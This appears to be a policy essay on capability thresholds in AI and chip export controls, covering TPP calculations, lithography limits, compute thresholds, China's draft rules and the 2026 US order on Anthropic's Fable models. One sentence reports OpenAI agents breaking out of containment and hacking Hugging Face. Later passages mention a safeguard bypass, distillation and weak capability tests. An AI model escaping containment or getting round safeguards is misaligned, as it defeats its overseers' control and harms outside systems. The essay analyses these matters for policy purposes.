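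Filters that block dangerous requests act earlier. In another case from May 2026, a researcher outside the United States spent weeks planning work on adapting a deadly bird flu to mammals. The account had an automatically generated username and a privacy-service email address, so a list check would have had nothing to match. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of request on its stronger models, leaving the researcher with the weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that these gave mainly clerical help. It does not claim that the researcher meant harm.

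The filters worked without identifying anyone, but they cannot detect a user's intent. Two other researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins with little interference, because the same work could lead to medicines. Anthropic concluded that filters alone cannot separate medical from harmful uses, and that it can safely offer the most advanced biology capabilities only to vetted users.

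## How capability thresholds are defined and measured

A capability threshold doesn't depend on who the customer is, so it applies equally to a listed institute, its unlisted subsidiary and a student with a stolen access key. Applying one requires measuring what the model can do. Anthropic, for example, had to work out which of its models had the most advanced biology capabilities before it could reserve those capabilities for vetted users.

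Regulators and companies measure capability both directly and by proxy. A direct measure tests what a model can do, such as find and exploit a flaw in a program. A proxy is a quantity that is easier to count and usually rises with ability, such as training compute or the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the model's weights).

| Measure | Quantity | Who measures it, and when | What an outsider can check |
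|---|---|---|---|
| Ability tests (direct) | Success at chosen tasks | The developer, sometimes with invited testers, once the model exists | Published scores, or the test itself if the outsider can use the model without its safeguards |
| Training compute (proxy) | Arithmetic operations used in training | The developer, roughly before training and precisely afterwards | An estimate based on the chips and time involved |
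| Parameter count (proxy) | Numbers in the model | The developer, when designing it | The exact count, if the weights are public |
| Chip performance (proxy) | Peak speed, adjusted for the length of the numbers | The chipmaker, when designing it | The data sheet, or a purchased chip in a laboratory |

A developer knows roughly how much compute it plans to use before training begins, so a proxy such as training compute can give early warning. Different people calculating a proxy also get much the same result, whereas two teams testing the same model may get different results because one is better at prompting it.

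### Chip performance in one number

The US threshold for AI chips is the most precise of these measures. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the chip's work when it trains or runs an AI model. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets usually count the multiplication and the addition separately, so an exporter can multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length.

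For example, Nvidia gives the peak speed of its A100, a data centre chip from 2020, as 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second.

| Length of the numbers | Nvidia's figure (trillion operations per second) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 624 | 4,992 |
| 16 bits | 312 | 4,992 |
| 32 bits | 19.5 | 624 |

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Without the bit length, a chip could double its score by handling numbers half as long. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest counts, so the A100's TPP is 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for sparse data, which contains many zeros that the chip can skip, but the rule excludes those figures.

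A chip's performance density is its TPP divided by its area. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0, just above the rule's limit of 5.92 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The density test makes it harder to get around the main limit by buying many small, efficient chips that each score below 4,800.

The exporter needs no laboratory, and a customs officer with the data sheet could repeat the calculation. TPP omits some factors that matter for AI, such as how fast the chip can read from memory. BIS recognised this in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains that, when reviewing certain notified sales, BIS would also consider whether memory bandwidth exceeded 1,000 gigabytes per second.

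Regulators can also add up TPP across chips to limit quantities. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS would generally have approved exports to most countries until a country's total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP, equivalent to about 158,000 A100s. A single buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 5,400 A100s, without a licence. The data centre rule of November 2026 also uses a total.

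A limit on quantity still requires checking identity, since somebody has to know which purchases belong to the same buyer. The AI Diffusion Rule, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), grouped purchases under each buyer's ultimate parent company. The buyer had to certify that it was still under the limit across all its suppliers. A buyer with several undisclosed shell companies could therefore have exceeded the limit without any supplier noticing.

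### Why regulate the product and not the buyer's plans

In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute argue in detail for thresholds on the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. China cannot buy the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, but its chipmakers have bought many older ones that use deep ultraviolet light. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that current controls depend too much on the generation of chip a tool is meant for and the use the buyer declares. A factory can buy a tool for making older chips and then use it to make much better ones.

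Chipmakers can expose the same layer of a chip several times to get finer lines than a single exposure allows, a technique called multi-patterning. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre-generation chips in 2022. Fedasiuk and Torres describe SMIC using a tool designed for 28-nanometre chips to make 7-nanometre ones, and possibly 5-nanometre ones.

Their solution is to control tools by wavelength, aperture, alignment accuracy and whether the lens works through a layer of water. These are useful because a standard formula in optics connects them to what the machine can print:

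finest line in one exposure = k × wavelength / aperture

The constant k depends on the process and can't fall below 0.25. One of the better older machines has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, so its limit is about 36 nanometres. A standard extreme ultraviolet machine has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, so its limit is about 10 nanometres. The name "7-nanometre" refers to a generation of chips, not a size, and the finest lines on these chips are about 20 nanometres wide. Two exposures can cut the older machine's limit to about 18 nanometres, but only if the machine aligns them very accurately. Alignment accuracy therefore distinguishes tools that can make advanced chips from those that can make only older ones.

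Under such a rule, officials would not need to decide whether a buyer was honest about its plans. They also would not have to prove that an exporter or importer knew about misuse. Fedasiuk and Torres count this as a major advantage, along with less work for BIS on individual applications. They also want a presumption of denial for all of China, because a factory that isn't on the Entity List can otherwise buy the tools legally. Servicing restrictions would depend on the machine's specifications too, so unlisted factories could not get their existing tools maintained.

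The number of machines sold makes this a practical concern. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market, shipped 129 of the more capable deep ultraviolet machines in 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese buyers got about 90 of them, enough to start several million wafers of 7-nanometre chips. The wafer estimate assumes that each machine runs at its theoretical maximum of 2.4 million exposures a year, so actual output would be lower.

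One objection is that China could buy the parts separately and assemble the machines itself. The American Enterprise Institute paper acknowledges this risk and proposes controls on vital components as well, but points out that assembling such a machine is far harder than buying one. A more serious drawback is that ignoring the buyer's intentions would also cut off some Chinese factories that want these tools for ordinary chips in cars and appliances, along with SMIC.

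The argument also holds only if someone can measure capability before the product leaves the seller's control. This is largely true of lithography machines, because optics limits what they can print and the maker knows their specifications before the sale. It is nearly as true of chips, because the maker knows their peak speed. No similar specification shows whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon, so rules for models have relied mainly on proxies.

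### Training compute and the US control on weights

Training compute is easy to define but takes some effort to count. A developer with access to its own records can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they achieved in practice. Suppose it trains a model on 25,000 A100s at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed:

25,000 × 312 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^18 operations per second

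At this rate, reaching 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) would take about 371 days. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates could make the same estimate, but would have to guess the 40 percent. A developer may also run many experiments on the same chips that aren't part of the final model.

One can also estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under that level.

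The AI Diffusion Rule set a threshold of 10^26 training operations for controlling model weights. It added an entry to the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained beyond this level, meaning models whose developers have not published the weights. Exporting these weights to any country would have required a licence. The rule exempted companies headquartered in 18 partner countries and territories, such as Japan and Germany, if they stored the weights securely. Companies based elsewhere faced a presumption of denial.

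The threshold could also rise. According to AGORA's copy of the rule, the entry did not apply to a closed model if its training took fewer operations than were needed to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. Suppose a company had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and another company then published the weights of a model whose performance would normally take 3 × 10^26. The first company could then export its weights freely, because restricting them would achieve little if anyone could download a better model. In January 2025 this made no practical difference, since King & Spalding knew of no open model that had exceeded 10^26 operations.

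This adjustment made the threshold much harder to apply than a simple count of operations. A developer would have had to compare benchmark scores and then estimate how many operations another developer would have needed to reach them, a number that depends on training efficiency. BIS's wording was also somewhat inconsistent, since it referred to an "aggregate" of benchmarks in one place and an "average" in another, and a model might qualify under one but not the other.

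Developers classified their own models, although they could ask BIS to confirm that a model fell outside the control. An outsider could not have checked a developer's count of training operations without its records. BIS also added a red flag for cloud companies helping to train a controlled model for a customer based outside the partner countries. They were to ask whether the customer intended to export it. A cloud company could have noticed a customer approaching 10^26 operations from the computing time it had sold, but not if the customer had split the work between several suppliers.

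The rule applied to foreign-made weights if the developer had used chips under US control, and to versions that a foreign company had modified. Approved data centre operators could fine-tune a controlled model outside the partner countries only if this used no more than 25 percent of the operations in the original training. Companies never had to comply with these provisions, because BIS announced in May 2025, the month when most of the requirements were due to apply, that it would drop the rule.

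### Three alternative tests in China

In October 2026, a month before BIS formally removed its control on weights, China proposed its own threshold at the same number of operations. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, which would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Companies need a licence to export restricted technologies. The public had until 15 November to comment.

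荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article, lists three alternative tests for large models. Meeting any one of them would be enough to make a model's core technology restricted:

- at least 10^26 training operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- ability among the top ten in the world.

A model can meet either the parameter test or the compute test without meeting the other. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, a design known as mixture of experts, and training compute depends mainly on the part they use. A model with 2 trillion parameters that used 100 billion for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is less than a fifth of the compute threshold, but the model would still meet the parameter test. A smaller model that trained for longer could meet only the compute test.

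According to 荣, three Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but 荣 places it in the global top ten, so the ranking test covers it and the parameter test does not. This difference matters less because DeepSeek has published the model's weights and the draft excludes technology that is already public. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so its developer could not rely on that exclusion.

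Of the three quantities, outsiders can check only the parameter count exactly, and only for open models. Companies have to supply the compute figure. A top-ten ranking requires somebody to choose the tests and decide how to combine them, and a model could be ninth on one leaderboard and fourteenth on another. A model could also leave the top ten without becoming less capable, because competitors had released better ones. The AI Diffusion Rule's threshold moved only when somebody published a better model, whereas a rival's closed release could change China's ranking.

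The draft also contains direct tests for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. An agent's technology would be restricted if it met any of these sets of figures:

| Ability | Scale | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Can split a task into at least 20 steps | At least 80% accuracy in splitting the task, and 90% success on the steps |
| Teamwork | At least 60 agents working at once | At most twice the time one agent takes, with at least 85% consistency |
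| Using other software | At least 200 outside tools | At least 90% accuracy in choosing a tool, and 90% success when combining three or more |

These figures depend on the tasks, so they are less precise than they look. An agent could succeed at 90 percent of the steps in booking travel but far fewer in repairing software. An agent could also meet these figures and still be fairly unreliable. If it had an independent 90 percent chance of success at each of 20 steps, it would complete all 20 only about 12 percent of the time.

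Other parts of the draft don't depend on how capable a model is. A company could not export a model trained on what China classifies as core data, and would need a licence to export one trained on "important" data, whatever its size. The draft would prohibit exports of high-performing agents that are mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. It also identifies some technologies by what they do, and would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding security flaws, even though the same skills are useful to defenders.

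The draft would not affect most ways of selling a model abroad. A ministry spokesperson quoted by 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, said that the controls would cover installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own computers, but not access through programming interfaces, apps and online services. Companies that publish their weights in future would get a licence almost automatically. Like the US control, the draft therefore restricts private transfers of the weights much more than use of the model.

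Without waiting for the final text, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部) has since 16 October required companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. Companies must give details of the recipient, the country and the intended use, so the ministry is collecting information about buyers even though its tests apply to the product. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with Chinese state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing.

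The same commentary argues that clear numbers save companies from guessing what regulators want. This is a fair point about compute and parameters, but less so about the top-ten test. According to 玉渊谭天, companies are now mainly concerned with whether clearer practical guidance will follow.

### Developers' own levels

AI companies' safety frameworks define thresholds in terms of harm. They describe a level of ability in a dangerous field and commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, a model reaches the "high" level in biology if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. The help must go beyond what tools available in 2021 provided. A model reaches the same level in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks,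 such as by running a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI may release a model at this level only with sufficient safeguards.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would filter dangerous requests more strictly and protect the model's weights better against theft. Such thresholds relate more directly to the harms people fear than a count of computing operations does, but they are much harder to measure because "meaningful help" is not a quantity.

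To test a model against a threshold's description, a developer chooses tasks that resemble parts of the harmful work, runs the model on them without its usual safeguards, and compares the results with those of people working alone or of experts. Even a direct test is partly a proxy, because nobody asks volunteers to build a working weapon. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which also used stand-in tasks, took eight weeks, a long wait for a company that wants to release its model within a month. Tests that a computer can mark are faster, but they measure knowledge better than practical skill.

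Outsiders can check the result by reading the developer's report, and a few government institutes and specialist firms test some models before release by agreement with the developer. 玉渊谭天 points out that testing a model costs far less than training it, so more researchers and governments could do it themselves. That is true of open models, which anyone can download and examine. Outsiders without special access to a closed model see only the version with safeguards, and its refusal of a dangerous request doesn't show whether the model could have carried it out.

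A developer can more easily show that a model has crossed a capability threshold than that it has not. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or tools.

Anthropic faced this difficulty when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed its weapons threshold, but it applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. OpenAI took a similar precaution in biology two months later with ChatGPT agent. This is a sensible way to treat uncertain results, but it lets a developer restrict a model without having shown it to be dangerous, and the restrictions also affect legitimate users. A regulator that adopted the same approach would have to decide how much testing a developer must do before ruling out a risk.

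## Where capability thresholds fail

### A fixed line goes out of date

BIS's control on model weights, China's draft catalogue and SB 53 all use a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 is a 2025 California law that requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less compute than that threshold, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Had BIS kept its control, the control would have missed most of the year's new models from one of the leading developers.

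In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous poster backslashN (2026) notes that many models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations, even counting the training that follows a model's initial training on text. The poster considers this bad news for international agreements that rely on inspecting large computing clusters, because a dangerous model may no longer need one. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replies that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26. If so, the threshold catches the strongest models but misses capable ones just below them.

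A compute threshold becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when a regulator set the threshold would take about 2.8 × 10^24 two years later. A cluster of 25,000 A100s that needed a year for the first training run would need about ten days for the second.

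Running a model gets cheaper even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in maths, science and games. Their study for the research group Epoch AI found that this price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

| Time since the regulator drew the line | Price of reaching a given score (13-fold fall a year) | Training compute for a given ability (sixfold fall a year) |
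|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100,000 | 10^26 |
| One year | About $7,700 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Two years | About $590 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

The price column doesn't directly measure training compute, since prices also fall when chips get cheaper, competition cuts margins, or companies sell at a loss to win customers. But lower prices matter for misuse. With the rule's threshold unchanged, a criminal who could afford one attempt at a task on the day the rule took effect could afford 169 two years later.

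For the newest abilities, which thresholds usually target, 169-fold is probably too low an estimate of the price fall over two years. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the slowdown is steady, the total fall over the two years is about 350-fold. Other estimates vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found annual falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the performance level, and another that found 24.5-fold on one maths test and 3.2-fold on a second. A regulator could not safely write any of these rates into a rule without revising it later.

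A training-compute threshold left at 10^26 operations soon stops serving its purpose, and whether it should rise or fall depends on what that purpose is. A regulator who wants to keep a particular ability from spreading, such as help with making a pathogen, has to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. After two years it would be about 3 × 10^24 operations, and would cover many developers whose models are far from the best. A regulator who only wants to cover the leading models has to raise it, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done when open models improved.

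A count of training operations misses some gains in capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that laws in several countries assumed that models become more capable through more pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Meanwhile, developers were getting gains by letting models reason for longer before answering. The paper also suggested that pretraining might be reaching its limits, which has not happened. Its point about reasoning still holds, because a developer can let a model reason for longer after training ends, and the count does not include that computation.

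### Can regulators keep the line current?

BIS revised its chip threshold a year after introducing it, so an agency can update a threshold when it has the power to. An early version of California's SB 53 let the state's attorney general redefine which developers the law covered, according to a California Assembly analysis. To answer the bill's opponents, lawmakers removed that power and excluded models below the compute threshold. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature conceded that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, and said that this might require another law.

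SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents has had trouble too. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that the state said this fell short of the threshold. As with the law's threshold for training compute, lawmakers had set this one before anyone had seen the events it needed to cover.

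A measure closer to ability might age more slowly. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Researchers often convert it to perplexity:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones, and better models have lower scores. An employee of the evaluation group METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. If a developer trains a better model on the same chips, the perplexity falls but the compute count stays the same.

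Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but raised several objections to using loss as a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit on it would push them to improve their models through more reinforcement learning instead.

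The remaining option is to test what models can do, regardless of what went into them. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. This would avoid the decay problem, but a small company might have to pay for tests to find out that the law doesn't apply to it. A compute threshold was supposed to avoid that expense, and under SB 53 such a company can see at once that it isn't covered.

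### Buying below the line, or before it moves

A product can fall below a technical threshold when it is sold and later be used for what the threshold was meant to prevent. Chinese chipmakers have used older lithography machines this way, by exposing the same layer of a chip more than once. The method is wasteful. According to the American Enterprise Institute, making a 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and the older machines have to repeat the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. Chinese factories so need up to twice as much machine time per wafer as TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader. At 5 nanometres, SMIC's costs are 40 to 50 percent higher than TSMC's, and as few as one chip in five may work.

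Buyers also had plenty of time before the controls tightened. The United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and reportedly reached an informal agreement with Japan and the Netherlands the following January. But the Dutch government, which controls exports by ASML, did not extend its rules to cover more of the advanced deep ultraviolet machines until September 2024. The American Enterprise Institute calls this a two-year window for stockpiling. ASML's sales to China were nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue. Some of that equipment went to factories that make ordinary chips, and it would have sold anyway, so the total doesn't measure how much buying the delay brought forward.

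Most of the roughly 800,000 AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025 also came from a stockpile, in this case of finished silicon that TSMC had made and Huawei had imported before US sanctions took effect. Late listings let individual buyers stockpile too, but a delayed threshold lets a whole country's industry do so at once.

The American Enterprise Institute estimates that China still has only 1 to 2 percent of the chipmaking capacity of the US-led industry. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, according to a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. These figures are good evidence that a leaky threshold still slows people down, but they don't isolate the threshold's effect, because China started behind and other controls applied at the same time.

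A threshold on servicing can affect lithography machines already in China, which a threshold on sales can't. The older machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does the work on site. Stopping it would gradually put the machines out of use, at least until Chinese engineers learned to do the maintenance themselves. It would also hurt ASML, cause a quarrel with the Dutch and probably bring Chinese retaliation. Software is harder to restrict. In December 2024 BIS restricted software that unlocks the settings needed for repeated exposures, but Chinese engineers have reportedly kept writing their own tools.

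Chip thresholds fail partly because BIS's measure, total processing performance, leaves out memory speed and the connections between chips, which both matter a great deal when a model runs long tasks. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A chipmaker could therefore keep improving a chip for this kind of work without bringing it any nearer to BIS's limit of 4,800. The US government acted on both omissions in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, according to a regulatory filing by Nvidia.

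Smugglers also get chips above the threshold past export controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. A better-placed threshold would not have stopped those shipments.

### Open weights, imitation and bypasses

Models spread more easily than machines. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the strongest closed ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that even open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The comparison used science and general knowledge tests, a combined index and a site where people vote for the better answer. An open model could match a closed one on all of these and still be worse at running a long hacking campaign, so the lag in dangerous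 abilities may be longer. Still, if a developer withholds a model today, people will probably be able to run something broadly similar at home fairly soon.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work on published models, but only at the right chokepoints. The chips needed to run a very large model are an obvious chokepoint, but a weaker one for models that fit on a home computer. An American threshold also does not bind a Chinese company that trains and publishes its own model. China's draft rules would not help much either, since they would license open releases almost automatically.

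Another route is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model gets part of the stronger model's performance without the full cost of developing it. Distillation also gets around a compute threshold, because the operations used to train the original model don't count towards the copy's total. Anthropic has warned that foreign actors may try it. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, repeats one source's claim that the White House suspected a "China-linked group" of gaining access to Mythos Preview. If the group did gain access, restricting the model to about 40 organisations did not keep it out. The claim is unconfirmed, and distillation requires a large number of answers as well as access. A developer can look for customers who collect answers in bulk, though they often use fraudulent accounts.

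Developers also release many models above a threshold with safeguards that block dangerous requests. People find ways around these safeguards, as most participants did in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. A reported bypass led to the US government's order against Fable in June 2026. Recorded Future thinks a permanent fix is very unlikely because the weakness comes from how language models work.

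A threshold can still be worth having if its safeguards are imperfect. Anthropic blocked the reported Fable bypass within weeks, and could do so for every user at once because it hosts the model. A developer can therefore recover when a threshold for hosted access fails, but a threshold for publishing weights has to be right the first time.

Because of leakage, most thresholds only delay access, perhaps by less than a year. Whether that delay is worth much depends on who uses the time.

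### Refusing the people who would have helped

A safeguard that ignores identity treats a hospital's security team and a gang attacking the hospital alike. Recorded Future reports that Fable's safeguards made legitimate security work harder, and that researchers were objecting even before Anthropic dealt with the bypass. The report gives no count of refusals, and Recorded Future's analysts belong to the profession that was complaining. But Anthropic, which had no reason to exaggerate the side effects of its own fix, also cautioned that the fix would block some harmless requests.

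The evidence is thinner for biologists. The two researchers in Anthropic's 2026 report who studied venoms and toxins met little interference, so the filters do let some ambiguous work through. But Anthropic built the filters, and its report covers misuse, so it would not include a scientist who gave up after a few refusals.

Some of the people refused access had nothing to do with the risk. According to Khawam, the June 2026 order required a licence for any foreign person to use Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer, including Americans, and did not restore them until 1 July.

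The stronger complaint about capability thresholds is that they hurt defenders more than attackers. How much a refusal hurts someone depends on how much worse their best alternative is. An attacker may be able to bypass the restriction, use a stolen access key or run an open model with its safeguards removed. A hospital's security team can't use stolen keys, and its lawyers may not allow the open model. Defenders also have to find all the serious flaws in their systems, while an attacker needs only one.

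I think this argument is right about abilities that people can already get elsewhere, but much weaker about abilities that only one or two restricted models have. Attackers have no good substitute for those models, and defenders may gain from the restriction even without access of their own. For example, if the 40 organisations with Mythos Preview repair widely used software, a small hospital gets the repairs in its next update. As open models catch up, a restriction that helped defenders in its first months starts to hold them back. On this view, a threshold should come with an expiry date, or at least a review when a comparable open model appears.

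Data on actual attacks are not yet conclusive. Epoch AI's figures, which Stewart links to, show that cyber incidents have stayed flat since Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. The safeguards may have worked, attackers may have been content with the tools they had, or attacks may take more than a few months to come to light. Still, the flat trend is some evidence against the idea that attackers have been racing ahead while defenders wait for permission.

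Refusals can also drive users to other models, a harm that a developer might not notice. Recorded Future reports that companies increasingly use open Chinese models, which are much cheaper than the leading American ones, and mentions GLM-5.2 as a recent model that people can run without central monitoring. Some of this switching would happen regardless of safeguards, but developers can no longer monitor the users who leave for such models because of refusals, and monitoring caught the extortionist and the French activist.

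Giving vetted defenders a less restricted model addresses most of these complaints, but it also requires knowing who the customer is, which a threshold had made unnecessary.

### Errors in the tests, and lines that nobody publishes

Thresholds based on tested ability depend on the tests working, as do the safety commitments that 16 AI companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker seeking better tests to fund, warned that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play.

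Chance is the simplest source of error. Suppose a rule restricts any model that succeeds at at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model's true success rate is 60 percent. With 20 tasks, it has about a 13 percent chance of scoring under half and going unrestricted. With 100 tasks, the chance drops below 2 percent, so a regulator can mostly solve this by using more tasks.

Longer tests don't help when the tester fails to bring out what the model can do. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, about an older Anthropic model, raised the concern that the UK's AI safety institute had been given only shallow access. Users have much more time than a tester and can apply techniques invented after the test. They can also retry. A model that succeeds at a break-in 10 percent of the time looks weak if the tester tries once, but somebody who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting in at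 least once, assuming the attempts are independent and the target doesn't notice.

A test can also be too easy to measure the most capable models. METR estimates the longest task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model can complete half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could estimate Mythos Preview's result only as "at least" 16 hours, about the most its tasks could measure. If a rule had set its threshold at 40 hours, METR could not have determined whether the model exceeded it. *My picture of the present in AI*, another forum post, describes that set of tasks as mostly saturated. Harder tasks would solve this, but they take longer to write and run, and models keep improving in the meantime.

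All of these errors make a model look less capable than it is, but other errors make a model look more capable. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its capabilities index, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A rule that relied on the index alone could restrict a model for skills that don't carry over to real tasks.

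If a test can be wrong in either direction, developers and customers need a way to challenge the result, which requires knowing the threshold. Recorded Future notes that in the June 2026 case the US government never publicly identified a threshold by which Fable was riskier than comparable models. It also warns that classified benchmarks would leave companies unable to predict when they might lose access to a model they depend on. A firm on the Entity List can at least read its own entry and write to the committee, though the procedure is slow and one-sided.

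Officials have reasons for some secrecy. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to fail them, and a published list of worrying abilities would help attackers. But neither concern requires officials to hide the capability threshold that triggers a restriction, or the general method of testing. They could publish those, keep the questions secret and let an independent reviewer with a security clearance check the scoring. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the reported bypass let Fable do nothing meaningfully more dangerous than less sophisticated models could already do. Without a published threshold, nobody outside the government could tell whether that answered the charge.

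## US rules that combine capability and identity

In 2026 the US government adopted three measures that combine capability and identity tests. The capabilities of a model or data centre determine whether a measure applies, and nationality, the location of a company's headquarters or approved-partner status then determines who gets access.

| Measure | What triggers it | Whom it excludes | Latest known state |
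|---|---|---|---|
| Order to Anthropic, 12 June | Concern about one model's hacking ability | Every foreign national | Lifted on 30 June |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | A classified test of hacking ability | At first, everyone except the government and trusted partners | Voluntary, with a framework still unpublished in mid-October |
| BIS data centre rule, 19 November | More than 12 million TPP of computing power | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau, unless BIS grants a licence | In force, with a deadline of 17 February 2027 for existing services |

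### The June order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, which blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos blocked fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems.

The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm that Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, stressed in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both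 models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

An online service usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these shows citizenship. A user in Texas may be a French engineer, and one in Lisbon may be an American on holiday. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, warned that the order could also cover foreign staff who used the models indirectly, for example through an employer's internal tool or an automated agent. Anthropic had one Friday evening to comply, and to keep serving Americans it would have needed proof of citizenship from the person behind each request.

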